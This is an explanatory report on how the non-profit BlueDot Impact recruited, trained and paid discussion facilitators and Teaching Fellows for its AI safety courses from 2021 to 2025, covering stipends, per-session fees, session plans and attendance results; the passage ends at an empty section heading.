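# How BlueDot Impact recruits, trains and pays discussion facilitators for its AI safety courses

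## The first facilitators and the £800 stipend, 2021 to 2023

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that runs free online courses on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and ways to reduce them. According to its *About us* page, more than 10,000 people have taken one. Its oldest course is AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), originally called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. The course has an alignment version, on the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and a governance version, on the laws, policies and institutions that might keep AI safe.

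The AISF course runs in rounds, each with its own application deadline and start date. The organisers sort the people they accept into cohorts, small groups that had about five people each in the early years. Each cohort usually meets by video call once a week to discuss texts that its members have all read beforehand. This learning phase lasts seven or eight weeks. A project phase of about four weeks follows, in which participants write or build something of their own.

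Each cohort has a facilitator, who leads the discussion without lecturing. When BlueDot Impact announced its early 2023 round, it described the facilitator as someone who guides the group through activities and knows enough about AI safety to answer questions. The organisers argued that people read more when others expect it of them, and that someone with more context can keep a discussion on course. Any number of people can read a public syllabus, but every five or six extra participants need another facilitator who knows the field and is free at the same hour each week for two months. Almost everything on record about how the organisers recruited, trained and paid facilitators comes from the organisers themselves.

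### From a reading group to BlueDot Impact

In 2020 the only regular activity for people in Cambridge interested in AI safety was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers could not tell whether they needed to know machine learning, got lost, and did not come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same basics. Dewi Erwan worked for Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group within the movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good. In November Erwan discussed these problems with Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind research engineer who was then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and Ngo offered to write a curriculum.

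From January to March 2021, ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world became the first to take the course, in two cohorts of five. Ngo led one cohort, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, led the other. The organisers wanted to test the readings and prepare the ten to facilitate later rounds, so the course itself served as the first facilitator training. This method is sensible but slow, since an expert has to teach for seven weeks to produce five possible facilitators. The organisers did not report how many of the ten went on to lead a cohort.

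Ngo revised the curriculum heavily after the pilot. At least one pilot participant continued to criticize it, commenting on a later version that the required readings now assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed that the question mattered and swapped in another text.

The course outgrew its host within two years. Jamie Bernardi, who had left the company Audio Analytic to do independent research on AI, has written that Erwan needed someone to run the AI safety course. Bernardi had spent four years getting to the front of the field and thought that others should have a faster way in. He, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in 2022. BlueDot explained in its founding announcement that the team behind the earlier rounds wanted to work solely on the courses. Most of the team stayed through the change of name, so BlueDot's later statements about 2022 come from people who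 were there.

### Summer 2021

Erwan expected about 50 applications for the second round, the first open to the public, and received more than 250. The organisers accepted 168 participants, partly based on how many facilitators they had.

The 28 facilitators led 33 cohorts of about five participants each; five facilitators led two cohorts each. Three facilitators focused on governance, and their cohorts replaced the last three weeks of the alignment curriculum with a short set of governance readings. The other 25 focused on technical work. The organisers sorted the facilitators roughly by background and counted 11 at the level of a computer science undergraduate, 13 with machine learning skills but no doctorate, three with a doctorate in machine learning and one machine learning professional. All had read about AI safety before, to varying degrees, and their experience of leading discussions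 ranged from none to extensive.

To form the cohorts, the organisers estimated each participant's and facilitator's knowledge of AI safety, expertise in machine learning and career stage, and ranked them accordingly. They divided the ranked participants into blocks of 15 and assigned three facilitators of similar rank to each block. Everyone in a block listed their free hours, and an algorithm by Thomas Woodside, who helped to run the programme, looked for three weekly times, each suiting a different group of five participants and a facilitator. The organisers grouped people of similar rank because a doctoral student in machine learning and a policy graduate need different explanations, and a facilitator can hardly give both in 90 minutes. Facilitators agreed afterwards that matching people by expertise was important. The scheduling software worked less well, and it did not work at all for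 applicants in India.

Facilitators received little preparation. The organisers offered them an optional one-hour workshop, where they discussed good practice and took turns playing the facilitator in a difficult discussion. They also had a written guide with general tips and discussion prompts for each week. Facilitators decided for themselves what to do with the answers to these prompts and how long to spend on them.

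In the survey at the end of the course, participants gave their facilitators an average of 8.41 out of 10 and the discussions 7.80, compared with 7.48 for the readings and 5.74 for the written exercises. Ratings varied more for discussions than for facilitators (standard deviations of 2.06 and 1.59), so some people evidently liked their facilitator more than the discussions. About 83% felt comfortable contributing. Those who did not mentioned that they knew less than the others, were more junior, or struggled with the language.

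These scores come from 83 people, about half of the 168. Roughly 120 had attended at least three quarters of the discussions. People who dropped out early were presumably less likely to fill in a form in the tenth week, so the averages should be read as mainly the opinion of those who stayed.

The exercises received a low mark, and many participants skipped them because, they said, facilitators never brought them up in the meeting. Participants seem to have done only the work that facilitators asked about.

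Fifteen of the 28 facilitators answered a facilitator survey. They rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 8.6 out of 10 and reported spending an average of 2.6 hours a week on it outside the sessions. On average, they had read 68% of the core readings and 38% of the further readings before the round began. Three quarters thought that at least one member of their cohort would probably spend a career on AI safety.

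Their advice to successors was mostly about running a room:

- Leave time to socialise at the start.
- Ask people what they want from the session.
- Pull the talk back when it wanders.
- Know the field's blog posts and articles very well.

One facilitator described the job as helping participants form their own thoughts and guiding that process in a good direction. Several strayed from the guide and were pleased with the results. One had participants spend the first ten minutes reading the prompts, adding their own and voting on which to discuss. Another kept a shared document for questions and comments. A third asked each participant to pick a week, summarise its readings and chair that week's discussion. All three methods give the group part of the facilitator's work, and the organisers planned to include the shared document and the assigned summaries in their advice for the next round.

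Erwan admitted that a few cohorts seemed to "whittle away to nothing" while others thrived, but he did not say how many. He thought better vetting and training of facilitators would help, as would closer matching. He also blamed the difficulty of rescheduling across distant time zones and his own slowness to break up failing cohorts. Nobody compared the cohorts that collapsed with those that thrived, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the facilitators. The survey average of 8.41 does not rule out a handful of bad groups, since their members could have left before the survey.

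These first facilitators were probably volunteers, though the organisers never quite said so. They don't mention pay in their account of the summer, and they seem to have offered none when they began recruiting for the next round in October 2021. They added the money to the call only on 10 December.

### The £800 stipend

For the next round, which ran from January to March 2022, the organisers offered each facilitator £800, or about $1,000. Facilitators could take the money or donate it to Effective Altruism Cambridge or to EA Funds, a grant-making body in the same movement. The organisers said they wanted people with the right knowledge to be able to contribute whatever their financial situation. They probably also wanted to attract more facilitators, since they wrote in the same appeal that they expected more applicants than in the summer and that a lack of facilitators with relevant expertise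 would probably hold the programme back.

The organisers wanted people who were excited and knowledgeable about alignment or long-term governance, and who already knew at least half of the readings or concepts in one of the two curricula well enough to summarise them for others. Facilitators had to be available for about four hours a week for eight weeks. They did not need facilitation experience because the organisers would provide training and a weekly guide. The knowledge requirement was not high, and the average facilitator who answered the summer survey would have met it easily.

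At four hours a week for eight weeks, the £800 stipend came to £25 an hour. In another version of the call, the organisers estimated only two to three hours a week, which would raise the rate to between £33 and £50. The four-hour estimate seems more accurate, because summer facilitators had spent 2.6 hours a week outside sessions and a session lasted an hour and a half, for a total of 4.1 hours. At the organisers' own exchange rate, £25 was about $31. The same team later offered $50 an hour for a part-time contractor to maintain its scheduling tools.

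People in the effective altruism movement were debating payment at the time. *We should be paying Intro Fellows*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for stipends for both participants and facilitators in introductory effective altruism courses. Commenters worried that paying participants would attract people who came for the money, and that it would look strange to pay anyone to read moral arguments. By January 2023 these objections had helped change the author's mind about paying participants. The objections are much weaker against paying facilitators, who do a job for other people's benefit, and one critic wrote that it would be better to pay tutors. AISF had chosen to pay its facilitators a stipend and offer participants free places.

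The stipend did not end the shortage of facilitators. BlueDot Impact wrote in May 2024 that in 2022 it had struggled to find enough of them to match the number and quality of its participants. Staff sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking whether they were interested or could recommend someone, and considered the shortage a significant barrier to growth. BlueDot later turned to Teaching Fellows, who each led several cohorts.

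Part of the explanation is growth. The organisers made 342 offers for the alignment course in 2022. With five or six participants to a cohort, they needed between 57 and 69 cohorts, about twice as many as in the summer. The stipend may well have attracted facilitators who would not otherwise have applied, but its effect cannot be separated from the rise in demand because nobody published the number of facilitator applications before and after it was introduced. Few people knew half the curriculum at the end of 2021, which limited how many the stipend could attract, and many of them presumably had other evening commitments.

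BlueDot Impact put the cost of the 2022 round at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 places. If every cohort had six participants and its own paid facilitator, stipends came to around £46,000, or 30% of the total. With five participants per cohort, they came to about £55,000, or 36%. The true share was lower if some facilitators declined the money or led two cohorts for a single stipend. BlueDot did not publish a breakdown. Much of the remainder was probably staff time. Two people spent two weeks evaluating applications, and one worked full-time for three months on logistics.

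The sessions had changed little since the summer. BlueDot Impact says its 2022 discussion plans were a few open-ended prompts, and that the organisers had no idea whether people were doing the readings or who came to each meeting. Facilitators could report attendance on a form after the session, but the form was clumsy and most of them usually ignored it.

The governance branch also gained its own full programme alongside the alignment course. *AI Governance Course*, a forum post from late 2021, describes eight weeks of readings and facilitated discussions, along with speaker sessions and a four-week project. The £800 offer covered facilitators on both tracks, so recruitment now extended to people with governance expertise, of whom the summer round had found only three.

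### Careers after the 2022 round

BlueDot Impact estimated from application forms that 18 of the 342 people offered a place in 2022, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, staff checked the same people's LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and sent them a survey. They concluded that 123 were by then working on AI safety more or less full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is about 36%.

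There is no way to know how much of that rise was due to the facilitators. Every participant had one, so there is no comparison group. BlueDot did not compare one facilitator's cohorts with another's, and because attendance was mostly unrecorded, such a comparison would have been unreliable. The course's reading list, project or network of contacts might have mattered more than the weekly discussions.

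Even the effect of the course as a whole is uncertain. Of the 105 people who moved into the field, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot claims only that the course sped them up or made them better at the work. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes, based on their earlier plans and later survey answers, that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. The study does not compare participants with the 108 applicants who received no offer. The two years between the measurements were also unusual, because ChatGPT appeared and the number of jobs in AI safety grew.

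### From participant to paid facilitator

Few facilitators from this period wrote publicly about the work. The clearest account is Mitchell Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a set of notes on the course readings that briefly explains how he came to teach them. Reynolds took the course in 2021, in a cohort led by Michael Chen. In 2022 and again in 2023, the organisers offered him paid work facilitating one cohort. He had thousands of hours of training in machine learning, so he was not a typical beginner, but he followed the path the pilot had tried to create, in which people take the course and then return to lead it.

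Reynolds said he facilitated and wrote his notes to understand a difficult subject better, keep up with the research, practise explaining it, and meet people who might become colleagues. He also hoped that participants who went on to build more capable systems at large technology companies would at least know something about safety. As a bonus, he wanted to become known as a credible source on the subject and to contribute directly to making AI systems helpful, honest and harmless. He did not list money as a reason, and for him these reasons would have held at £400 or with no pay, though someone who could not spare 32 unpaid hours would be unlikely to have written such a list. According to his notes, the course offered a choice of topic for the seventh week. Reynolds preferred governance, but his cohort chose and studied agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems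 reason.

For the 2023 round, BlueDot Impact invited people who already had experience working on alignment to apply as facilitators. As written, this was a stricter requirement than familiarity with half of the reading list. BlueDot also said it had been working with teaching specialists to make the discussions more engaging.

In May 2023, Clifford asked in *Thread*, an open discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, what people who had taken the course thought of it. Most replies came from participants, who wrote mainly about what they had learned, and nobody wrote as a facilitator. One participant who had moved between cohorts early on wrote that "facilitators probably matter a lot" but did not elaborate. The same person found the sessions useful for using the wrong term, or saying something that made no sense, and being corrected. They added that next time it would be worth agreeing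 with the facilitator to send in questions a day ahead.

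## Teaching Fellows and pay per session, 2024 to 2025

In March 2024 BlueDot Impact planned to launch a course every month and had begun hiring Teaching Fellows on short-term contracts to lead five to ten cohorts each. Some were already working on that month's alignment round. Adam Jones, who built the round's curriculum, wrote in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) that the course website was particularly slow for them, probably because it had to load so much data, and that staff ended up sending them their cohort details separately.

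Standard facilitators continued alongside Teaching Fellows, usually with one or two cohorts of six to eight people. Teaching Fellows worked part-time to full-time for 16 weeks, with the further duties of helping the course designer improve the curriculum and session plans (step-by-step guides to each weekly meeting) and holding one-to-one calls with participants. In its advert for the June 2024 round, *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, BlueDot Impact also suggested that fellows might mentor new facilitators. BlueDot planned to run each of its three courses every four months, so a fellow who did well could expect work all year.

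### Choosing facilitators and fellows

BlueDot Impact required standard facilitators to know the curriculum and to have worked in a relevant area, such as machine learning research, public policy or corporate governance. They did not need to be working in the field at the time. They also needed fluent English and reliable equipment for video calls. BlueDot preferred people who had done AI safety research, had contacts in the field, or had used active learning, in which students learn through tasks and discussion instead of lectures.

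BlueDot's application form had asked facilitators how much of the course content they were "familiar with", to screen out people who knew very little. According to Jones, the question confused everyone the staff interviewed about it and did not help much in judging applicants, so BlueDot deleted it. For the March 2024 round, staff sent 81% of facilitator decisions within two days of the deadline, which suggests that they chose most facilitators from the form alone.

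BlueDot's mid-2024 adverts for Teaching Fellows set no strict requirements. BlueDot looked for facilitation experience and a strong grasp of machine learning or, for the role advertised in *AI Governance Teaching Fellow*, facilitation experience and an academic or professional background in governance. Candidates filled in a form that took less than 20 minutes, had a 40-minute interview and then went through reference checks.

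BlueDot later tightened its written criteria. Under BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment* and *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance*, candidates had to meet every requirement for a standard facilitator and also be able to ask good questions, explain technical concepts and moderate a discussion. BlueDot had treated these skills as a bonus in standard facilitators. The governance role was advertised with a January 2025 start. The interview now took 30 minutes, and candidates led a practice session with staff playing the participants. BlueDot no longer listed reference checks. Fellows had to apply two weeks before the main deadline, which left unsuccessful candidates time to apply as standard facilitators.

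A practice session is a better test than a form because it shows how someone leads a discussion. A half-hour session with colleagues playing students can show whether someone lectures or lets a silence continue, but it reveals little about how they will lead the same discussion for the tenth time that week.

### What a session paid

BlueDot replaced the flat £800 stipend of 2022 with a fee for each unit, which usually meant one week of the course. It paid £80 for a learning or training unit and £60 for an icebreaker or project unit, which took less time. A facilitator with one cohort received £240 for three training units, £60 for the icebreaker, £640 for eight discussions and £240 for four project meetings, a total of £1,180. Each further cohort added £940, because facilitators trained only once, so a facilitator with ten cohorts received £9,640. BlueDot paid after the course ended.

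Teaching Fellows earned the same unit rates as other facilitators. BlueDot advertised no extra fee for their curriculum work or one-to-one calls, so time spent on either lowered their hourly pay. A fellow who led ten cohorts in three rounds a year would have made just under £29,000.

The contracts did not guarantee that sum. BlueDot sometimes disbanded cohorts with poor attendance and adjusted the facilitator's pay accordingly. A facilitator whose only cohort was disbanded after the fourth discussion would have lost £560, unless they took on other facilitators' sessions. In the June 2024 alignment round, BlueDot disbanded several cohorts that had shrunk, which frustrated some facilitators. It gave one facilitator little warning and no chance to continue, and later said this was probably a mistake.

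BlueDot advertised the unit fees as equivalent to £27 to £40 an hour, based on the workload earlier facilitators had reported. But its description of the job told facilitators to expect five hours of work in each week of the learning phase: two to review the curriculum, two to lead the discussion and one for other preparation, administration and follow-up. At £80 a unit, that is £16 an hour. A facilitator had to finish in three hours to earn £27 an hour, and in two hours, the length of the discussion alone, to earn £40.

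BlueDot explained that the rate depended on how well facilitators already knew the material and how many cohorts they took. Both matter, as a few worked cases for one week of the learning phase show:

| Case | Hours | Fee | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cohort, all five expected hours | 5 | £80 | £16 |
| One cohort, no need to refresh knowledge | 3 | £80 | £27 |
| Ten cohorts, two hours of reading in total, one hour of other work per cohort | 32 | £800 | £25 |
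| Ten cohorts, two hours of reading in total, half an hour of other work per cohort | 27 | £800 | £30 |
| One cohort, discussion only | 2 | £80 | £40 |

Spreading the reading across ten cohorts is therefore not quite enough to reach the advertised range. The other work must also take less time per cohort, which is plausible when a fellow uses the same session plan ten times.

The calculation above also leaves out the lower-paid units. BlueDot estimated that a project week took two to three hours, so its £60 fee came to between £20 and £30 an hour. The January 2025 advert put a fellow's workload at two to three hours per cohort per week. If that held for the 13 weeks with meetings, and each training unit took four hours, a fellow earned about £24 to £35 an hour over the whole round. A newcomer with one cohort who needed all the expected hours earned £18 or £19 an hour, less than the £25 an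 hour that the 2022 stipend worked out to at four hours a week. The advertised rate was roughly right for experienced fellows but overstated the pay of newcomers, who were the most likely to need the guidance.

### The case for fewer facilitators

The main argument for the new role was capacity. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, wrote that the number of facilitators BlueDot could attract had usually limited the number of places, and had done so again in March 2024. Staff had debated whether to aim to admit every good applicant or only good applicants, but in practice the limit had left them no choice.

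The cap mattered because staff could not reliably predict which applicants would do well. Of the participants BlueDot later classed as strong, 20% had been rated only "neutral" when they applied. Jones also looked up a few people the course had rejected and concluded that it should probably have accepted them. With more places, BlueDot could have taken more of these borderline applicants. Jones credited the Teaching Fellow programme, "among other interventions", with increasing the number of places, but did not say how many it had added.

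BlueDot also planned to grow quickly. In June 2024 it told potential donors that it had trained 800 people in 2023 and expected to train about 3,000 in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025, for which it would need more Teaching Fellows as full-time facilitators. It now says it trained 3,500 people in 2024. At eight people per cohort, that would be about 440 cohorts. Staff would have to make at least 220 appointments over the year if each facilitator led two cohorts in a round, but only 44 if each led ten. Fellows may also have been easier to schedule. BlueDot had demand for sessions at almost any hour, and someone who teaches for a living can lead one on a weekday morning, when a researcher with a job would be at work.

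One fellow with ten cohorts cost £9,640, compared with £11,800 for ten standard facilitators with one cohort each. The £2,160 difference is nine sets of training fees, or between £27 and £36 per participant. BlueDot expected its total cost per student to fall from £1,200 in 2023 to £550 in 2024, so lower facilitator fees can explain only a small part of the drop. Fellows may have saved more in staff time, because BlueDot had fewer facilitators to recruit, train and answer.

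In May 2024 BlueDot claimed that Teaching Fellows had allowed it to expand "while improving discussion quality". It attributed this to the practice session at selection, specialised training and constant practice on the job. In its adverts, it also said that fellows tended to be better placed to help participants have an impact after the course, and gave more nuanced feedback on the curriculum.

In its adverts from mid-2024, BlueDot attributed these advantages to facilitators "who facilitate multiple cohorts", but in later adverts it attributed them to Teaching Fellows. Selection may explain much of the original observation, since people who are good at leading discussions are more likely to want a second cohort, and staff are more likely to give them one. Participants benefit either way if the best facilitators teach more of them, but the observation doesn't show that giving an average facilitator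 ten cohorts makes them better.

No published figures appear to compare Teaching Fellows' cohorts with the rest. BlueDot could probably have produced some, because by 2024 it was recording attendance at every session. In its review of the June 2024 alignment round, BlueDot did not separate fellows from other facilitators, and it tentatively attributed the round's main improvements to changes in the project phase. It also interviewed participants from that round and found that sessions varied a lot. Some were lively, while in others participants and facilitators did not always follow the instructions. BlueDot did not report which of these sessions fellows had led, and nobody who had dropped out replied to its interview invitations.

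### What participants might lose

BlueDot's adverts listed no drawbacks, but giving one fellow many cohorts seems to have some. Ten working researchers leading one cohort each would put 60 to 80 participants in touch with ten people in the field, whereas one fellow leading all ten cohorts would give the same participants only one such contact. BlueDot had told prospective facilitators that they might meet future collaborators or colleagues in their cohorts and would learn a lot about each person's potential. A standard facilitator could do the work alongside a full-time job, but a fellow with ten cohorts, working up to 30 hours a week, could hardly do so.

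The other worry is whether fellows know the subject well enough. The participants BlueDot interviewed were impressed by facilitators who could name papers relevant to a discussion or project, and some felt that only the facilitator could clear up their confusion. Participants also liked facilitators who commented on their written answers and project proposals. With two to three hours per cohort, two of them spent in discussion, a fellow has at most an hour left for six to eight people, or about ten minutes each. Choosing a poor fellow also does more damage when it affects 80 participants instead of eight.

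The extent of these drawbacks depends on who took the job, and few Teaching Fellows are publicly named. *Elise Racine*, a staff profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, describes a former Teaching Fellow who is a doctoral candidate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Jacob Haimes led cohorts for BlueDot from February 2024 while managing research projects at the AI safety organisation Apart Research and working for the Odyssean Institute. In *Jacob Haimes Resume* (2025), he reports more than 45 participants in the first year, enough to fill about six to eight cohorts. He does not use the title Teaching Fellow, and the cohorts may have been spread over several rounds. At least these two stayed active in the field, which suggests that a fellow with a moderate load could combine teaching with other work.

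Neither has published a detailed account of the job. In the notes to *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), an episode of his podcast Into AI Safety, Haimes wrote that he "had a great experience" as a contracted facilitator. This is weak evidence, because he was encouraging listeners to apply and his guest was a friend who works at BlueDot. A participant in the March 2024 round thanked the facilitator Diogo Cruz for "gentle guidance and mentorship" in a testimonial that BlueDot Impact chose to publish. An unnamed facilitator from the same round told staff that keeping up with the course's Slack channels took more time than they would have liked.

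### The five-day courses

In 2025 BlueDot Impact began offering one-week courses. Its *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* required three hours a day, and its *AI Governance Fast-Track* included five facilitated discussions in a 15-hour week. BlueDot still recruited Teaching Fellows for some courses that met weekly, including one on the economics of transformative AI, but the job was different on the one-week courses.

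According to BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Safety*, fellows met groups of five to eight people for one or two hours a day, Monday to Friday. The hours changed each week to suit participants' availability, whereas on the longer courses they had been fixed. BlueDot promised discussion documents and a Slack channel but no longer mentioned training, one-to-one calls or work on the curriculum, so the role it described was leading discussions. Fellows also knew each group for only five days, which left less time to learn who was promising or to help with a project.

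The pay in this advert cannot be right. BlueDot listed £4,940 for five cohorts and £9,640 for ten under the words "For each week", but these are the totals for a 16-week round. At the advertised minimum of £27 an hour, £4,940 would pay for 183 hours, more than the 168 in a week. Ten cohorts with two-hour discussions would also have meant 20 hours of calls a day. BlueDot almost certainly copied the table from the older adverts. If the £80 unit fee still applied, a fellow would have earned £400 for a cohort's five discussions, or £2,000 for five cohorts.

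The two roles later became less distinct. BlueDot Impact's *Expression of Interest*, a general recruitment notice, directed would-be Teaching Fellows to the ordinary facilitator application. BlueDot also switched from unit fees in pounds to $250 a session. It kept the Teaching Fellow title, and promised that the leader of each cohort in its 2026 course, *Frontier AI Governance*, would be "a Teaching Fellow working in AI governance". In 2024, fellows only needed to have worked in a relevant area at some point.

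## Training, session plans and results in the 2024 alignment courses

The alignment rounds that began in March and June 2024 are the best-documented example of BlueDot's facilitators at work, because BlueDot published its session plans and Jones reviewed both rounds in detail. BlueDot wrote the March reviews mainly for its own staff, though it thought potential funders might also find them useful. In those reviews, Jones admitted many mistakes, but had also designed much of what was being reviewed.

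### Two weeks of training

Facilitators trained for two weeks before a round began. Each week they studied alone for two hours and joined a two-hour group discussion with BlueDot staff. The total of eight hours was much longer than the optional one-hour workshop of 2021. According to BlueDot Impact, the training covered facilitation skills, not AI safety. *Facilitator Training* describes the aim as teaching the theory and practical skills of leading an engaging discussion. BlueDot paid for three training units but described only two weeks, and did not explain the third unit.

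Two academics, Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, had helped design an earlier version of the training in January and February 2023. It consisted of two 90-minute meetings, each with an hour or two of preparation. *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills* describes BlueDot's facilitators as experts in the subject who needed some skill in teaching and leading groups. Saeri and Noetel then adapted the training for effective altruism organisers in Australia and New Zealand, and their account of that course is the best guide to what BlueDot's facilitators probably practised. In that course, trainees took turns leading a discussion for about 15 minutes, and then everyone wrote feedback. They also learned a cycle for group discussion: ask a question, pause, pick someone to answer, listen, elaborate on the answer and sum up.

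Seven people completed the survey at the end of the adapted course. Most rated the course "very helpful", and average confidence rose by half a point on a five-point scale, with the smallest gain in asking questions. The survey was small and didn't measure how well the trainees' groups learned. Saeri and Noetel also doubted that the training would scale easily, because some trainees had most valued the atmosphere the two leaders created, in which people felt safe to fail and try again. A growing organisation can't reproduce that with written instructions. BlueDot does not appear to have published an evaluation of its own training.

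### One session, minute by minute

The second weekly session of the March round introduced AI safety and lasted an hour and fifty minutes. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* divides it as follows:

| Time | Activity | What participants did (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Open questions | Wrote down questions about the readings (5), read each other's (2), discussed the main ones (8) |
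| 0:15–0:50 | Common AI safety arguments | Voted on statements (5), compared votes in pairs (10), talked as a group (15), wrote a takeaway (3) |
| 0:50–0:55 | Break | Rested (5) |
| 0:55–1:35 | Case studies | Heard the instructions (2), taught each other in pairs (7 and 7), explained the cases to the group (21) |
| 1:35–1:50 | Wrap-up | Wrote takeaways and feedback (5), discussed them (5) |

The timings add up to 100 minutes, which leaves ten for overruns and moving people between video rooms. Participants spent 49 minutes talking as a whole group, 24 in pairs and 20 reading or writing. The facilitator's only scheduled time for explaining anything was the two minutes of instructions.

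In the voting activity, participants marked how much they agreed with six statements. One was that AI powerful enough to transform society would arrive within 15 years, and another was that good AIs would protect people from bad ones. Participants voted on gut feeling, then met in pairs to find out which beliefs explained their different votes. The facilitator could add two statements based on the opening questions.

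This is a version of think-pair-share, in which people think alone, talk to one other person and then talk as a group. Other sessions used it without a vote. In the third session, participants worked out how to use human feedback to train a chatbot to follow Wikipedia's style manual, then compared their answers in pairs. Before the group discussion starts, even a quiet participant has written an answer and discussed it with a partner. The facilitator can then begin by asking one or two people to summarise what their pair discussed.

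The case studies used an activity BlueDot calls teach-swap-explain. Before the session, each participant researched a case in which an AI system did something its designers did not want. One person in each pair then taught their case to the other without looking at notes. The learner asked questions until they could explain from memory what the designers wanted, what the system did, and whether the misalignment was outer (the designers set the wrong goal) or inner (the system learned a different goal from the one they set). After seven minutes, the facilitator messaged all the rooms to tell the pairs to swap roles. Back in the group, the facilitator picked two to four learners to explain the case they had just heard, and their teachers said whether they had it right.

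In 2021 many participants skipped the exercises because facilitators never brought them up. Someone who skips the exercise before a teach-swap-explain session has nothing to teach, and their partner will notice. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that participants consistently named these activities among their favourites, partly because they felt accountable for doing the work. The activities still depend on everyone preparing, and one participant told BlueDot Impact in an interview during the June round that they disliked the activity because others in the cohort had not researched their cases in much depth or had chosen the same one.

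In the first session, the facilitator had to do some acting for a role-play. The cohort learned that within 24 hours a fictional company would release an AI able to do many remote jobs, and had to agree on a plan. Partway through, the facilitator revealed that North Korea had stolen the model. Most participants found the role-play engaging, but some doubted that it was realistic. BlueDot changed the scenario and gave facilitators more help answering questions about it.

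### Testing and adapting the plans

BlueDot tested each session on lead cohorts, which met before the others. In the March round, the first lead cohort met on 27 February, five days before the official start. Staff watched recordings, read the comments in the session documents and revised the plans. They found that lead cohorts agreed too much in the voting activities, so they tried different statements over the week. Afterwards, Jones still thought the statements needed to be more controversial.

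Revisions to the session plans continued during the round, so BlueDot told facilitators to wait until just before their session to copy the plan into their cohort's document. Later cohorts presumably got a better plan, but facilitators who prepared several days ahead risked working from an outdated version.

BlueDot invited facilitators to adapt the activities in the session plans to their group and reminded them that the timings were guidelines. After staff noticed that small cohorts wanted more group discussion and large ones wanted more time in pairs, they changed the facilitator training to say that activity lengths could vary accordingly. The participants BlueDot interviewed in June liked facilitators who let a good discussion run over slightly and cut a poor one short. They also liked facilitators who put questions to people who had not spoken for a while, or who asked whether AI companies'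 claims were true.

Pair discussions worked less well for the hardest technical ideas, because sometimes neither partner knew the answer. The March plans told facilitators to drop in on the pairs during these activities. With eight participants in four rooms, a facilitator had at most two and a half minutes per pair in a ten-minute activity.

Jones found that the facilitator's questions made a large difference to group discussions of safety proposals. Asking "how could you improve" a proposal seemed to work better than asking only why it might fail, or whether it would be useful. The fourth session, for example, covered debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. Participants had to suggest ways to make it more robust, such as letting the judge ask questions. The finding is an impression from watching sessions and reading feedback,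 not from a controlled comparison, but it makes sense because people who are asked to improve a proposal must work out both what is wrong with it and how to fix it. BlueDot added better prompts to the session plans during the round.

### Attendance and projects

Participation was much higher in the 2024 rounds than in the previous alignment course:

| Round | Attended the last learning session | Submitted a project |
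|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% |
| March 2024 | 74%, later given as 71% | 36% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% |

Project quality also seemed to improve. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 56% of submissions were high-quality, up from 42% in March. Overall, 28% of June participants produced a high-quality project, up from 15%. But the standard may have shifted, because June was the first round for which BlueDot formally recruited judges. It had previously relied on staff, contacts and some facilitators.

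The figures for 2023 are the weakest evidence. Jones called the 44% a best estimate, and wrote in another review published the same day that BlueDot had no attendance data for a previous alignment course. The 17% is hard to compare with later figures because, according to BlueDot Impact, the 2023 project phase was its first and focused more on tasks such as career planning than on research.

Jones did not explain why March's 74% later became 71%. Attendance fell in June by four or seven points, depending on which March figure is used. Jones suggested that this was because BlueDot had added a session, which lengthened the course by a week. This doesn't fit well with the March review, where Jones had argued that one session more or less hardly mattered, since attendance had slipped only from 75% to 74% between the sixth and seventh sessions. At that rate, an extra week would explain about one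 point of the fall.

Jones also compared March's attendance with the completion rates of eight-week online courses, which are usually 2% to 15%. The comparison favours BlueDot because anyone can enrol in many such courses, while BlueDot chose its participants from more than a thousand applications.

Attendance is a poor measure of individual facilitators. BlueDot received 1,052 requests to switch cohorts during the March round, so a participant could attend every week but have several facilitators. In the project phase, some participants skipped the group meeting and spoke to their facilitator one-to-one, and the attendance figures don't include those conversations.

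In the survey after the March round, BlueDot asked participants what they had found most valuable. Of those who responded, 63% praised the readings and exercises, 50% the group discussions and 20% the facilitators. The question was open-ended, so respondents who didn't mention their facilitator were not necessarily dissatisfied, and facilitators presumably deserve some of the credit for the discussions they led. Jones also sent the survey to people who had dropped out, but did not report how many answered.

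BlueDot changed much else between 2023 and March 2024:

- It rebuilt the curriculum and wrote its own introductions to difficult topics.
- It published course dates and explained the course better on its website, so applicants had a clearer idea of what they were signing up for.
- It began to remove people automatically if they missed two sessions in a row, although a bug also removed some who should have stayed.
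- It reimbursed participants for better microphones and offered small grants for projects.

For the June round, BlueDot kept cohorts together during the project phase and gave participants examples of earlier projects, templates for proposals and write-ups, and more explicit weekly goals. Jones had also planned to prioritize doctoral students, because 27% of those in the March round had produced a high-quality project. If BlueDot did so, some of the improvement in projects came from admitting different people.

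Any of these changes could have raised attendance or submissions, and as in 2022, there was no comparison group without facilitators. Facilitators were part of some of the changes, since participants whose cohort stayed together usually kept the same facilitator. Jones was unsure which changes to the project phase had helped, and ruled out only the feedback on project proposals, which BlueDot had tested separately.

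### What facilitators complained about

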